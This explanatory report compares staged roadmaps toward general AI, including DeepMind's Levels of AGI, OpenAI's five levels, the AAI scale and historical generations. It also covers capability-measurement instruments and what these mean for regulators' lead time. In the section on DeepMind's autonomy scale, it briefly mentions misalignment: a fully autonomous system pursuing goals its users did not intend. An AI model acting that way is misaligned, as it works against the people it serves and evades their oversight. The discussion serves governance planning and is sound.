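# Staged Pathways from Generative AI to General Intelligence and Their Use in Governance Planning

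## What is a staged pathway to general AI, and why do governance planners use one?

A staged pathway describes the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a sequence of stages, with or without dates. One common version has four stages: generative models, which write; reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering; agents, which carry out tasks by themselves; and general intelligence, which matches people across most cognitive tasks. Planners in governments, companies and research institutes use these sequences to decide which rules they need in place before each kind of system exists.

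Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, used a path of this kind to model how countries compete over AI. Generative AI, from late 2022, answered each prompt and kept no memory of it afterwards. Reasoning AI could interpret a prompt in several steps and compare plans for satisfying it. Agentic AI combines the abilities of both and pursues complex goals autonomously. This last stage matters to their analysis because, they say, agentic AI draws much more electricity than its predecessors and needs liquid cooling, so a country may have to upgrade or replace its older data centres. They therefore count agentic AI as the "1st Generation" of national AI power, much as air forces number generations of fighter aircraft. They also note that tool-using agents developed in parallel with reasoning models, so the stages did not strictly follow one another.

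Regulators are concerned more with duties than with power supplies. A system that only writes text can mislead its reader, but one with access to a mailbox can also delete the mail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Its companion report on agents lists principles such as least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and traceable identity. Neither principle applies much to a system that only produces text. A planner who expects agents within two years can start drafting such rules now.

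### The kinds of system along the path

A generative model learns patterns from existing data and produces text, images, code or other content that resembles that data. If a user asks it to plan a weekend trip, it writes an itinerary based on what it learned in training about geography, transport and food.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones), to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning model wrote out what each line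 might imply, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, and answered "coffee bean". The extra steps take computing power every time someone uses the model.

An agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Developers typically build one by adding software, known as scaffolding, that gives a model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. An agent given the same weekend trip as its goal could compare fares and buy the tickets; Manus, a popular agent described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, can already make purchases online. Each stage mostly adds to the one before it. A reasoning model is still a generative model with further training, and an agent need not contain a new kind of model. It is harder to settle where agency begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, describes existing definitions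 as nebulous, with roots in fields from cybernetics to philosophy. It does not choose among them, but applies its own inclusion criteria.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable still. The *Singapore Consensus* defines it as AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level, while some other definitions use the ability of large organisations as the threshold. Existing systems approach both levels unevenly, with "jagged" abilities that are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading systems at the end of 2025 solved graduate-level science problems but could still lose track of a multi-step project after a simple error.

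### Where the path ends

Definitions of AGI, the last stage of the pathway, differ. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI as matching or exceeding human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and classes it as hypothetical. A system that outperforms people at most paid work but fails at many cognitive tasks that nobody pays for would have reached the last stage under the charter's definition but not under the report's.

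Other definitions set different endpoints. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces an early one to 1997, when the concern was international security. It required a system to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial condition for AGI, maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors.

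Many definitions also no longer include physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would, among other things, grease a car. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the common meaning narrowed to what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet, once it was obvious that robots would keep struggling with objects. A pathway needs a robotics stage only if its endpoint includes physical tasks like the one Minsky described.

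The choice of definition also affects forecast dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, set out eight families of definition. They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which is close to human-level AGI, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Not all of the 69-year gap reflects beliefs about technology, because the wording of survey questions alone can shift estimates by ten to 15 years within a single definition. Still, a ministry and its advisers could be planning for dates decades apart if they used different definitions. Sarma and colleagues also describe wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought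 they had.

### The five elements of a pathway

Every staged pathway combines some or all of the following elements.

- The *axis* is what the pathway ranks. It may be capability, or the authority that people hand over to a system, or the spread of AI through the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products and from the onset of measurable social change. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are ranking different things.
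- The *boundaries* are the conditions that a system must meet to count as having entered a stage. A test score can serve as one. So can a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. An adjective such as "advanced" cannot, unless somebody attaches a test to it.
- The *order* is the claim that one stage comes before another. It may be a claim about necessity (no agents without reasoning) or only a record of what happened to come first.
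- The *dates* are the years, or ranges of years, in which someone expects a stage to begin or believes that it began.
- The *duties* are what developers, users or governments must do once a stage arrives. A duty needs a trigger: the date, quantity, test result or declaration that brings it into force.

A single scale poorly describes a system whose abilities vary widely. Some researchers prefer a capability profile, a set of separate scores for different abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe a version with ten domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception.

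A pathway need not have all of these elements. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages of agent autonomy without dates. Assisted agents only recommend, and people decide. Collaborative agents plan and carry out work with people. Under supervised autonomy, agents perform constrained tasks independently while humans review them, and under governed autonomy they work more freely within auditable boundaries. Agents are supposed to move up as they demonstrate reliability, alignment and operational safety. The stages reflect how much authority people delegate to an agent, so the same software could be at the lowest stage in a hospital and the highest in a warehouse.

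The best-known capability scales, OpenAI's five levels and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, also mainly rank capabilities and serve only secondarily as timelines, if at all. Commentators have questioned their boundaries and endpoints. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI sat on OpenAI's scale, and Scientific American pointed out that DeepMind's paper did not specify which tasks to test.

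*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) separates its stages of AI only by date, without tested boundaries. It adopts an existing five-stage history of AI and adds a sixth stage. The fourth stage runs from 2010 to 2020, the fifth follows 2020, and the sixth, the rise of agentic AI, covers 2024 and beyond. Autonomous agents already appear in the fifth stage, so a reader could not tell from a system's behaviour whether it belonged to the fifth or the sixth. Wrong dates also make the sorting unreliable, and the history puts ChatGPT's public release in 2021, a year too early.

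Laws can also impose duties without relying on a staged pathway. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can apply this trigger without believing that AI will develop through a sequence of stages.

### Three meanings of time

"Time" has three meanings in governance frameworks, and the word "stage" goes with each of them, which makes the meanings easy to confuse.

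Calendar time is when something happens or takes effect. For example, the duties in the AI Act begin between six and 36 months after the law's publication, whatever AI systems can do by then.

The order of development can be described without predicting dates. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks with if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specific safeguards once their models reach a predefined threshold. These commitments apply whether a model reaches the threshold next month or in ten years.

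Life-cycle time follows one system from design to retirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, in which developers gather and clean the data, train a base model on it, refine that model with further training, build it into a working product, release the product, and then monitor and update it in use. A rule that requires testing before release is tied to this life cycle, and it can apply equally to a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026. A company may take a product through all six stages without the field as a whole advancing. The life cycle repeats with every new system at every point on a staged pathway, which instead tracks calendar time and the order of development.

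### Slow law and fast systems

Planners want a pathway mainly because of lead time, the time between starting work on a rule or institution and having it in operation. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) illustrate the resulting "pacing problem" with the history of the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and lawmakers approved it in March 2024, and ChatGPT appeared between those dates. The draft sorted AI by the risk of each application. That scheme did not fit foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others build applications on, so negotiators added a clause for them midway. Reuel and Undheim argue that if these models had become widespread after enactment, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

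Agents followed the same pattern. Anthropic launched Computer Use, which lets a model operate a computer, in October 2024, and OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025. The earliest agent-specific guidance among the examples in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) is a list of security risks from December 2025, fourteen months after the first of those products. A framework from Singapore followed in January 2026, and a standards initiative from the US agency NIST in February. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says agentic AI emerged over roughly eighteen months, while laws and standards take years. The figure depends on when one thinks agents began, but a three-year drafting process is longer than either period.

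Planners who act before the evidence is in may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting leaves people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners treat AGI forecasts as scenarios, much as defence ministries prepare for contingencies whose probability they cannot agree on. Scenarios are coherent descriptions of plausible futures, used to test plans rather than to make predictions.

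Others distrust staged pathways altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". If she is right, the pathway has no final stage. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025) objects to fixed categories in general, arguing that the same model raises very different governance problems in different settings. It proposes instead tracking changes in who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and who answers for it when something goes wrong.

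## How do the main roadmaps define their stages?

Designers of AI roadmaps have ranked systems in four ways: by performance compared with people, by the role a system could fill, by scores on a set of measurements, and by period of AI history. Levels on one scale cannot be converted into levels on another. OpenAI uses "agents" for level 3 of its scale, systems that can take actions for a user. Google DeepMind uses the same word for its highest level of autonomy, which it expects only from systems that match or outdo the top 1% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. A law that imposed duties on "agents" or "level 3 systems" would therefore have to specify which scale applies.

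### Performance compared with people

DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates AI systems on two dimensions. Performance (depth) is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The framework puts narrow and general systems in separate columns because a system can be very good at one task and useless at everything else, like a chess program that beats every human player.

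| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowds of human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
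| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is ASI) |

The version of September 2025 calls level 4 "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso", but it keeps the placements from 2023.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which sets a higher bar than comparing it with the whole population. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging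 overall.

An overall rating can hide the combination of skills that matters most for safety. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous even at a modest overall level. They recommend that developers publish each model's levels across different skills in its documentation, which would in effect supplement the overall rating.

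The levels also place rival definitions of AGI on one scale. Some researchers argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could attempt almost anything, which corresponds to Emerging AGI. Most other definitions best fit Competent AGI, while the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what a system can do and differ only over which level to call AGI.

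Morris and colleagues derived the framework from six principles, which they drew from nine earlier definitions:

1. Capabilities count, and processes do not. A system need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. A definition needs both generality and performance. A model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough in any useful sense.
3. The tasks are cognitive and metacognitive. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not a requirement, whereas learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are.
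4. Potential is enough, without deployment. Legal, social or ethical obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.
5. Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.
6. The framework should describe the path to AGI and not only an endpoint.

The fourth principle has a drawback for regulators. The image generator DALL-E 2 counts as Expert because it draws better than most people can, but it was perhaps only Competent in the hands of the many users who could not write prompts good enough to get such pictures. A regulator needs the Expert rating to judge what a skilled person could do by misusing the model, but probably needs the Competent rating to predict how it will affect illustrators next year.

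A larger gap is that the framework deliberately proposes no benchmark. It leaves open which tasks count, how many a system must pass and whether any are compulsory. It predicts that the pass mark will be very high but probably below 100%. It also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if 95% were enough, a critic could list many failures without showing that the system had missed the level.

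*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey that took up the six principles, reduced the scale to three levels and changed what separates them. "Embryonic" AGI equals or beats people on particular benchmark tasks. The middle level can replace people in many tasks, but people still have to build it. "Ultimate" AGI improves itself with no human involvement, so the upper boundary depends on who does the development work. DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead treats the 2023 levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of separate cognitive abilities, much as the OECD's capability indicators use separate scales.

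### The comparison with driving automation

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The SAE levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full self-driving). Morris and colleagues credit them with making discussions of policy and progress clearer, and hoped that levels of AGI would do the same. They borrowed the idea of a shared, numbered scale that includes a level 0 for comparison.

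The analogy has limits. Driving is one activity, so the SAE scale has no need of a generality column. It also ranks the degree of automation, in other words how much of the driving the car does. The performance grid ranks something else, namely how good the system is. The closer relative of the SAE scale is a second one in the same paper, which describes how people and AI divide the work:

- Level 0, no AI: a person does everything.
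- Level 1, tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, for example with a grammar checker.
- Level 2, consultant: the AI has a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it, as when a language model summarises documents.
- Level 3, collaborator: person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals.
- Level 4, expert: the AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks.
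- Level 5, agent: the AI is fully autonomous.

Better performance "unlocks" more autonomy, but people can still choose to give a system less. Even when fully self-driving (level 5) cars are common, a learner, an examiner or a driver whose sensors have failed in a storm may need a manually driven (level 0) car. Morris and colleagues expect the consultant role to become likely with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI, and the agent role only with Exceptional AGI or ASI.

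They assume that a fully autonomous system, their level 5, acts in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Yet they also list misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its users did not intend, among the risks of that level. It is therefore unclear where on the scale to put a system that acts alone and does the wrong thing, which is the kind of system a regulator would worry about.

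The paper links risks to levels on both scales. At the consultant level, people may trust the AI too much, and at the Expert level of performance, AI may displace workers across many industries. The most extreme risks become more likely at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. The paper does not specify what a developer must do on reaching any of these levels.

### The role a system can fill

OpenAI's scale of July 2024 classifies AI systems by the jobs they could take on. Its five levels became public through Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, which reported that the company had presented them to employees at an all-hands meeting that week. Bloomberg also reproduced an internal OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* relayed these definitions, but the two accounts do not match exactly.

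| Level | One-line definition in the document | Condition in Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | Conversational language | Can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools |
| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
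| 4, Innovators | Can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5, Organisations | Can do the work of an organisation | Can do the work of an organisation |

The differences matter most at levels 3 and 4. A program that books a restaurant table is an agent under the one-line definition, but not under a definition that requires an agent to be able to work for days. Similarly, software that searches old patents for an engineer aids in invention but doesn't invent anything, so it reaches level 4 only if aiding is enough.

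An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the meeting took place and that the company considered itself at level 1 and close to level 2. A person whom Bloomberg did not name said that leaders also demonstrated a GPT-4 project with signs of human-like reasoning. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels, which the company considered a work in progress and might change after feedback from employees, investors and its board. Neither account mentions a test, a pass mark or an outside judge.

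The reported conditions leave a tester with many decisions to make. "Several days" could mean elapsed time or the amount of work a person does in several days. A fast system might finish a week of human work in an hour, and a slow one might spend three days on a trivial errand. Time horizons avoid this ambiguity because they count skilled-human working time. The doctorate condition is also ambiguous because it does not name a subject, and a chemist's training is little help with a problem in tax law. Axios suspected that AI companies were just replacing one set of vague terms with another, and that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

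Another objection, made in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, is that the five items are separate applications of AI rather than levels. Plenty of people work independently but cannot solve problems at doctorate level, and many organisations that run grocery shops or taxi fleets employ nobody with a doctorate. If the same holds for machines, a system could run a business (level 5) without being able to invent anything (level 4), or invent things without being able to work alone for days (level 3). OpenAI may have had a reason why one level has to come before another, but the published accounts do not give one.

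The scale also has no level for AGI, the omission that Goldman questioned. The Decoder equated the charter's definition of AGI with level 5, a reasonable reading that OpenAI had not confirmed. Under the company's structure at the time, its board decided when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. The board's decision would therefore have large commercial consequences, but it was not tied to any level on the scale.

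### Numeric gates

Chojecki (2025), a researcher at the firm ulam.ai, complains that ladders like these describe stages without giving a way to measure them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* replaces the descriptions with numbers. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could extract. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0, a fixed script, to AAI-4, which Chojecki calls full AGI, with an additional AAI-5 for superintelligence.

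The scale has ten axes, each scored from 0 to 1. These are the default minimum scores for the upper levels:

| Axis | What it measures | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions completed without interruption | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | Share of task families handled well enough | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps completed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
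| Memory | Retention over days and retrieval of stored facts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools, and success when their interfaces change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Self-revision | Verified gains from changes the system makes to itself | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sociality | Gain from using several agents instead of one | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Reliability and safety of a robot | optional | optional | optional |
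| World model | Accuracy of the probabilities the system states | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed to standard, relative to cost | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Scoring even a single axis, such as self-revision, takes several steps. Suppose an agent adds a new search index to its own software, and its score on a held-out test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy of the agent rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so 0.02 of the 0.06 gain came from something other than the index, and the agent gets credit for the remaining 0.04. The tester multiplies that credit by the share of the work the agent did without people. If that share is 0.9, the contribution is 0.036 before a final rescaling.

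Each level has further conditions, which Chojecki calls gates:

- AAI-0 covers scripted office automation. It works almost without interruption on its script and fails when anything changes slightly.
- AAI-1 covers agents built on language models. They need an autonomy score of 0.5 on bounded tasks, a planning score of 0.3, and at least three tools that work at least 60% of the time under mild changes.
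- AAI-2 requires self-improvement in at least one domain for seven days running. The system must also keep at least 80% of its original overall score for seven days while websites and software libraries change around it, with no human repairs.
- AAI-3, or "baby AGI", requires a set rate of improvement in several domains and project memory over at least 30 days. The system must find and install a new kind of tool by itself, and the resulting gain must vanish when testers disable the tool.
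- AAI-4 requires parity with human professionals in every family of tasks, at a cost that competes with expert teams. Both the maintenance test of AAI-2 and the expansion test of AAI-3 must keep succeeding.

An overall index combines the ten scores as a weighted geometric mean, $C = (\prod_x x^{w_x})^{1/W}$, where $x$ is the score on an axis, $w_x$ is its weight and $W$ is the sum of the weights. This penalises systems with uneven scores. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5 and the geometric mean gives 0.3. A single zero makes the index zero. Since self-revision is zero at both AAI-0 and AAI-1, a payroll script and a language-model agent both get an index of zero, and only the gates separate them.

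*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a second paper by the same author, sets a stricter rule against unevenness. A system must meet the level's threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, so strong reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. The score for each family is the lowest one across all its sets of tests. The system must also stay above the thresholds when testers vary the tests and the environment. Levels of AGI is more lenient, because a general system needs to reach its level only on most tasks.

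However, the two papers define the levels differently. In the first, AAI-2 is a self-improving system. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* defines AAI-2 as a broadly capable assistant with short-term memory, and AAI-4 by sustained self-improvement. It gives no threshold values. If a regulator attached a duty to "AAI-2", the duty could apply to self-improving systems or to ordinary assistants, depending on which paper the courts consulted.

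The numbers in the first paper also depend on choices that testers have yet to make. Testers convert a raw result into a score by picking a lower anchor, such as a well-tuned language model, and an upper anchor, such as a team of experts, and measuring how far the system has got from one to the other. If the anchors are 0.4 and 0.8, a raw planning result of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.5, which is too low for AAI-3. If they are 0.2 and 0.7, the same result becomes 0.8, which is high enough. The paper also requires a rate of improvement that someone must publish in advance as a constant, but gives no value for it. Its placements of present-day systems come from synthetic experiments.

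Chojecki also offers a theorem that an AAI-3 system will become a superintelligence in finite time. The proof assumes that every score below its threshold keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate, and that the rate of self-improvement keeps increasing. The conclusion follows mostly from the first assumption, since anything that rises at a fixed rate will cross a finite threshold. The second assumption cannot hold indefinitely, because constant gains would eventually push the index past its maximum of 1. The theorem depends on uninterrupted progress and provides no evidence that real systems will progress in this way.

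### Generations and periods

Historical schemes sort systems into eras, often with little or no testing. *AI Generations* (Wu, You and Du, 2025) distinguishes four. AI 1.0, or Information AI, recognises patterns, as in spam filters and image classifiers. AI 2.0, or Agentic AI, makes decisions in digital settings, as in automated trading and the Go program AlphaGo. AI 3.0, or Physical AI, covers robots, drones and self-driving cars. AI 4.0, or Conscious AI, is a speculative generation that would set its own goals, direct its own training and possibly be self-aware.

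Wu and colleagues explain these generations by what limited progress at different times. From the 1950s to about 2012, researchers mainly lacked good algorithms. Then graphics processors made it practical to train large neural networks, and computing power became the main source of progress. Since 2024, they argue, the scarcest resource has been specialised, high-quality data. This account helps explain why AI advanced when it did, but it does not set boundaries between the generations, because several of them developed under the same constraint.

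Wu and colleagues accept that the generations overlap, and call them layers of capability instead of isolated steps. Companies still use AI 1.0 methods to filter spam, and a video site's recommendation system may belong to AI 1.0 or AI 2.0 depending on whether it adapts to viewers in real time. Large language models are harder to place because they have no generation of their own. The authors treat them as a precursor of AI 4.0, so a planner who took the numbering literally would conclude that chatbots are more advanced than surgical robots. The authors also describe DeepSeek, a family of Chinese language models, as an early prototype of self-improving AI.

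AI 4.0 also conflicts with the first principle of DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which excludes consciousness because no agreed method can detect it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but still name their last stage after consciousness. The other conditions of AI 4.0, such as a system directing its own training, would be easier to observe and matter more to a safety regulator.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* divides its history into six stages by date. The first stage, before 2000, relied on rules programmers wrote by hand. Statistical methods for processing language followed after 2000, and deep learning around 2010. The last three stages cover generative models, autonomous agents and, from 2024, agentic and physical AI. The first five stages come from a review by Hosseini and Seilani.

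Several of these dates are inaccurate or inconsistent. The stage dated "around 2010" includes the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, but researchers introduced it in 2017. The paper also cites the EU's AI Act as an example of AI governance developing particularly during the fourth and fifth stages, although the Act was approved during the sixth.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The paper dates the release to 2021, the year of the proposal. This error matters more in a history of governance because it makes the Act's drafters seem to have overlooked a product that was already on the market or about to be.

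The historical schemes also give different dates for the start of Agentic AI, because they define "agentic" differently. *AI Generations* includes any system that learns to make decisions towards a goal, such as AlphaGo, which dates from 2016. The six-stage history uses the term for systems that carry out complex tasks for users with little oversight, so its agentic stage starts at least eight years later.

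*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a 2024 paper on models that developers release openly, uses near-, mid- and long-term stages defined by adoption and technical advance rather than elapsed time. If adoption stalls, the mid-term stage starts later, whereas the dated milestones in a scenario such as AI 2027 can turn out to be wrong. However, someone has to measure adoption and decide how much is enough for a new stage to begin. Two countries could also be in different stages in the same year, so these definitions may suit a national ministry better than a treaty.

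### Which boundaries could an outsider test?

| Scheme | Axis | Boundary | Order | Dates | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Percentiles of skilled adults, on tasks not yet chosen | Rising performance; individual skills may come in any order | None for future levels | None; it links levels to risks |
| OpenAI's five levels | Role a system can fill | One-line descriptions, with a few reported conditions | Numbered, without a published reason | None | None |
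| AAI scale | Ten scores, plus self-improvement | Numeric gates that depend on the testers' anchors | Rising thresholds | None; some tests last 7 or 30 days | None |
| AI 1.0 to 4.0 | Kind of activity | Descriptions | Overlapping layers | Approximate historical phases | None tied to a generation |
| Six-stage history | Period and main technique | Years | Chronological | Yes, some of them wrong | None; it loosely matches existing rules to periods |

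Anyone can check whether a product came out before or after 2024, but the release date doesn't measure what the product can do. An outsider can also test most of the narrow column of Levels of AGI. For example, chess players are ranked, so a tester can easily check whether a program beats the best of them. The general column is much harder to test because it requires an agreed set of tasks and, for each task, results from a sample of skilled adults. Until those exist, an outsider can show that a model reaches the 90th percentile in translation or tax advice, but not that it is an Expert AGI.

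On OpenAI's scale, level 3 is the easiest of the higher levels to turn into a test. A tester would have to decide whether "several days" means clock time or human working time, choose a set of jobs and set a success rate. To test level 5, they would first have to choose an organisation, since running a taxi firm is very different from running a hospital. For AI 4.0, a tester could look for systems that choose their own goals or direct their own training, but there is no accepted way to detect consciousness.

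The AAI scale has the most explicit procedures, and an outsider with ordinary access to a system could carry out some of them. For example, a tester can score the system's world model by asking for probabilities and later comparing them with what happened. To apply the gates from AAI-2 upwards, a tester also needs records of every change the system made to itself, a frozen copy of the system for comparison, a full account of the resources it used and, at AAI-3, the ability to switch off a newly installed tool. For a commercial model, probably only the developer has all of these, so a regulator who used AAI-2 as a trigger would first need a legal right to inspect them.

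## How is a real system placed on a stage?

To place a system on a stage, a rater has to decide which abilities count, which tests represent them, which people the system should match, how to turn results into scores, and how to combine the scores into one label. Two raters can test the same system honestly and still report different stages, because each decision leaves room for judgement.

Three recent instruments handle these decisions differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) contains a taxonomy of mental faculties and a protocol for testing them.

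| | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Nine, including two for robots | Ten, none of them physical | Ten, with motor control as a small part of one |
| Evidence | Existing tests, competitions and expert judgement | Tasks that anyone can set and mark | Private tests that a third party has checked |
| Human comparison | Average people or experts, depending on the ability | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with at least secondary education |
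| Score | Level 1 to 5 for each ability | Up to 10 points for each domain | Share of the human sample that the system outperforms |
| Overall result | None, though level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI | Sum of the points | None, only a profile |
| Systems rated | The best of November 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None; the examples are hypothetical |

### Choosing the abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most major clinical intelligence tests. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of statistical work on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

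The OECD chose abilities that people use at work: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. DeepMind's taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

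The lists differ on some abilities. Speed is worth a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but DeepMind's researchers recommend measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The OECD has a separate scale for creativity, but DeepMind's researchers doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and judge it objectively. The OECD also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of the beta release.

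Physical skills make the largest difference. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system with perfect cognitive skills and no body would therefore get 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

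Weights within a domain also matter. In *A Definition of AGI*, calculus is worth two points out of 100 and planning is worth one. A regulator assessing whether a model could run a long project unsupervised would probably reverse those weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

### Choosing the tests and the people

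Good tests exist for only some of these abilities. Researchers have built language and vision benchmarks for decades, but the OECD found no comparable formal assessments of social interaction or creativity, so its experts used their own judgement for those. DeepMind's researchers found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

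The DeepMind protocol therefore requires private test questions and an independent audit of both the tasks and the results. Each task should target a specific ability. The set should include tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, and use several formats, because a quirk of a single format can raise or lower every score. The researchers say they are working with academics to build such tests.

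Hendrycks and colleagues instead described tasks without fixing a set of questions. To test long-term memory, for example, a tester might introduce the system to someone and ask for that person's name the next day. Anyone can invent new versions of the task, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different testers may reach different scores.

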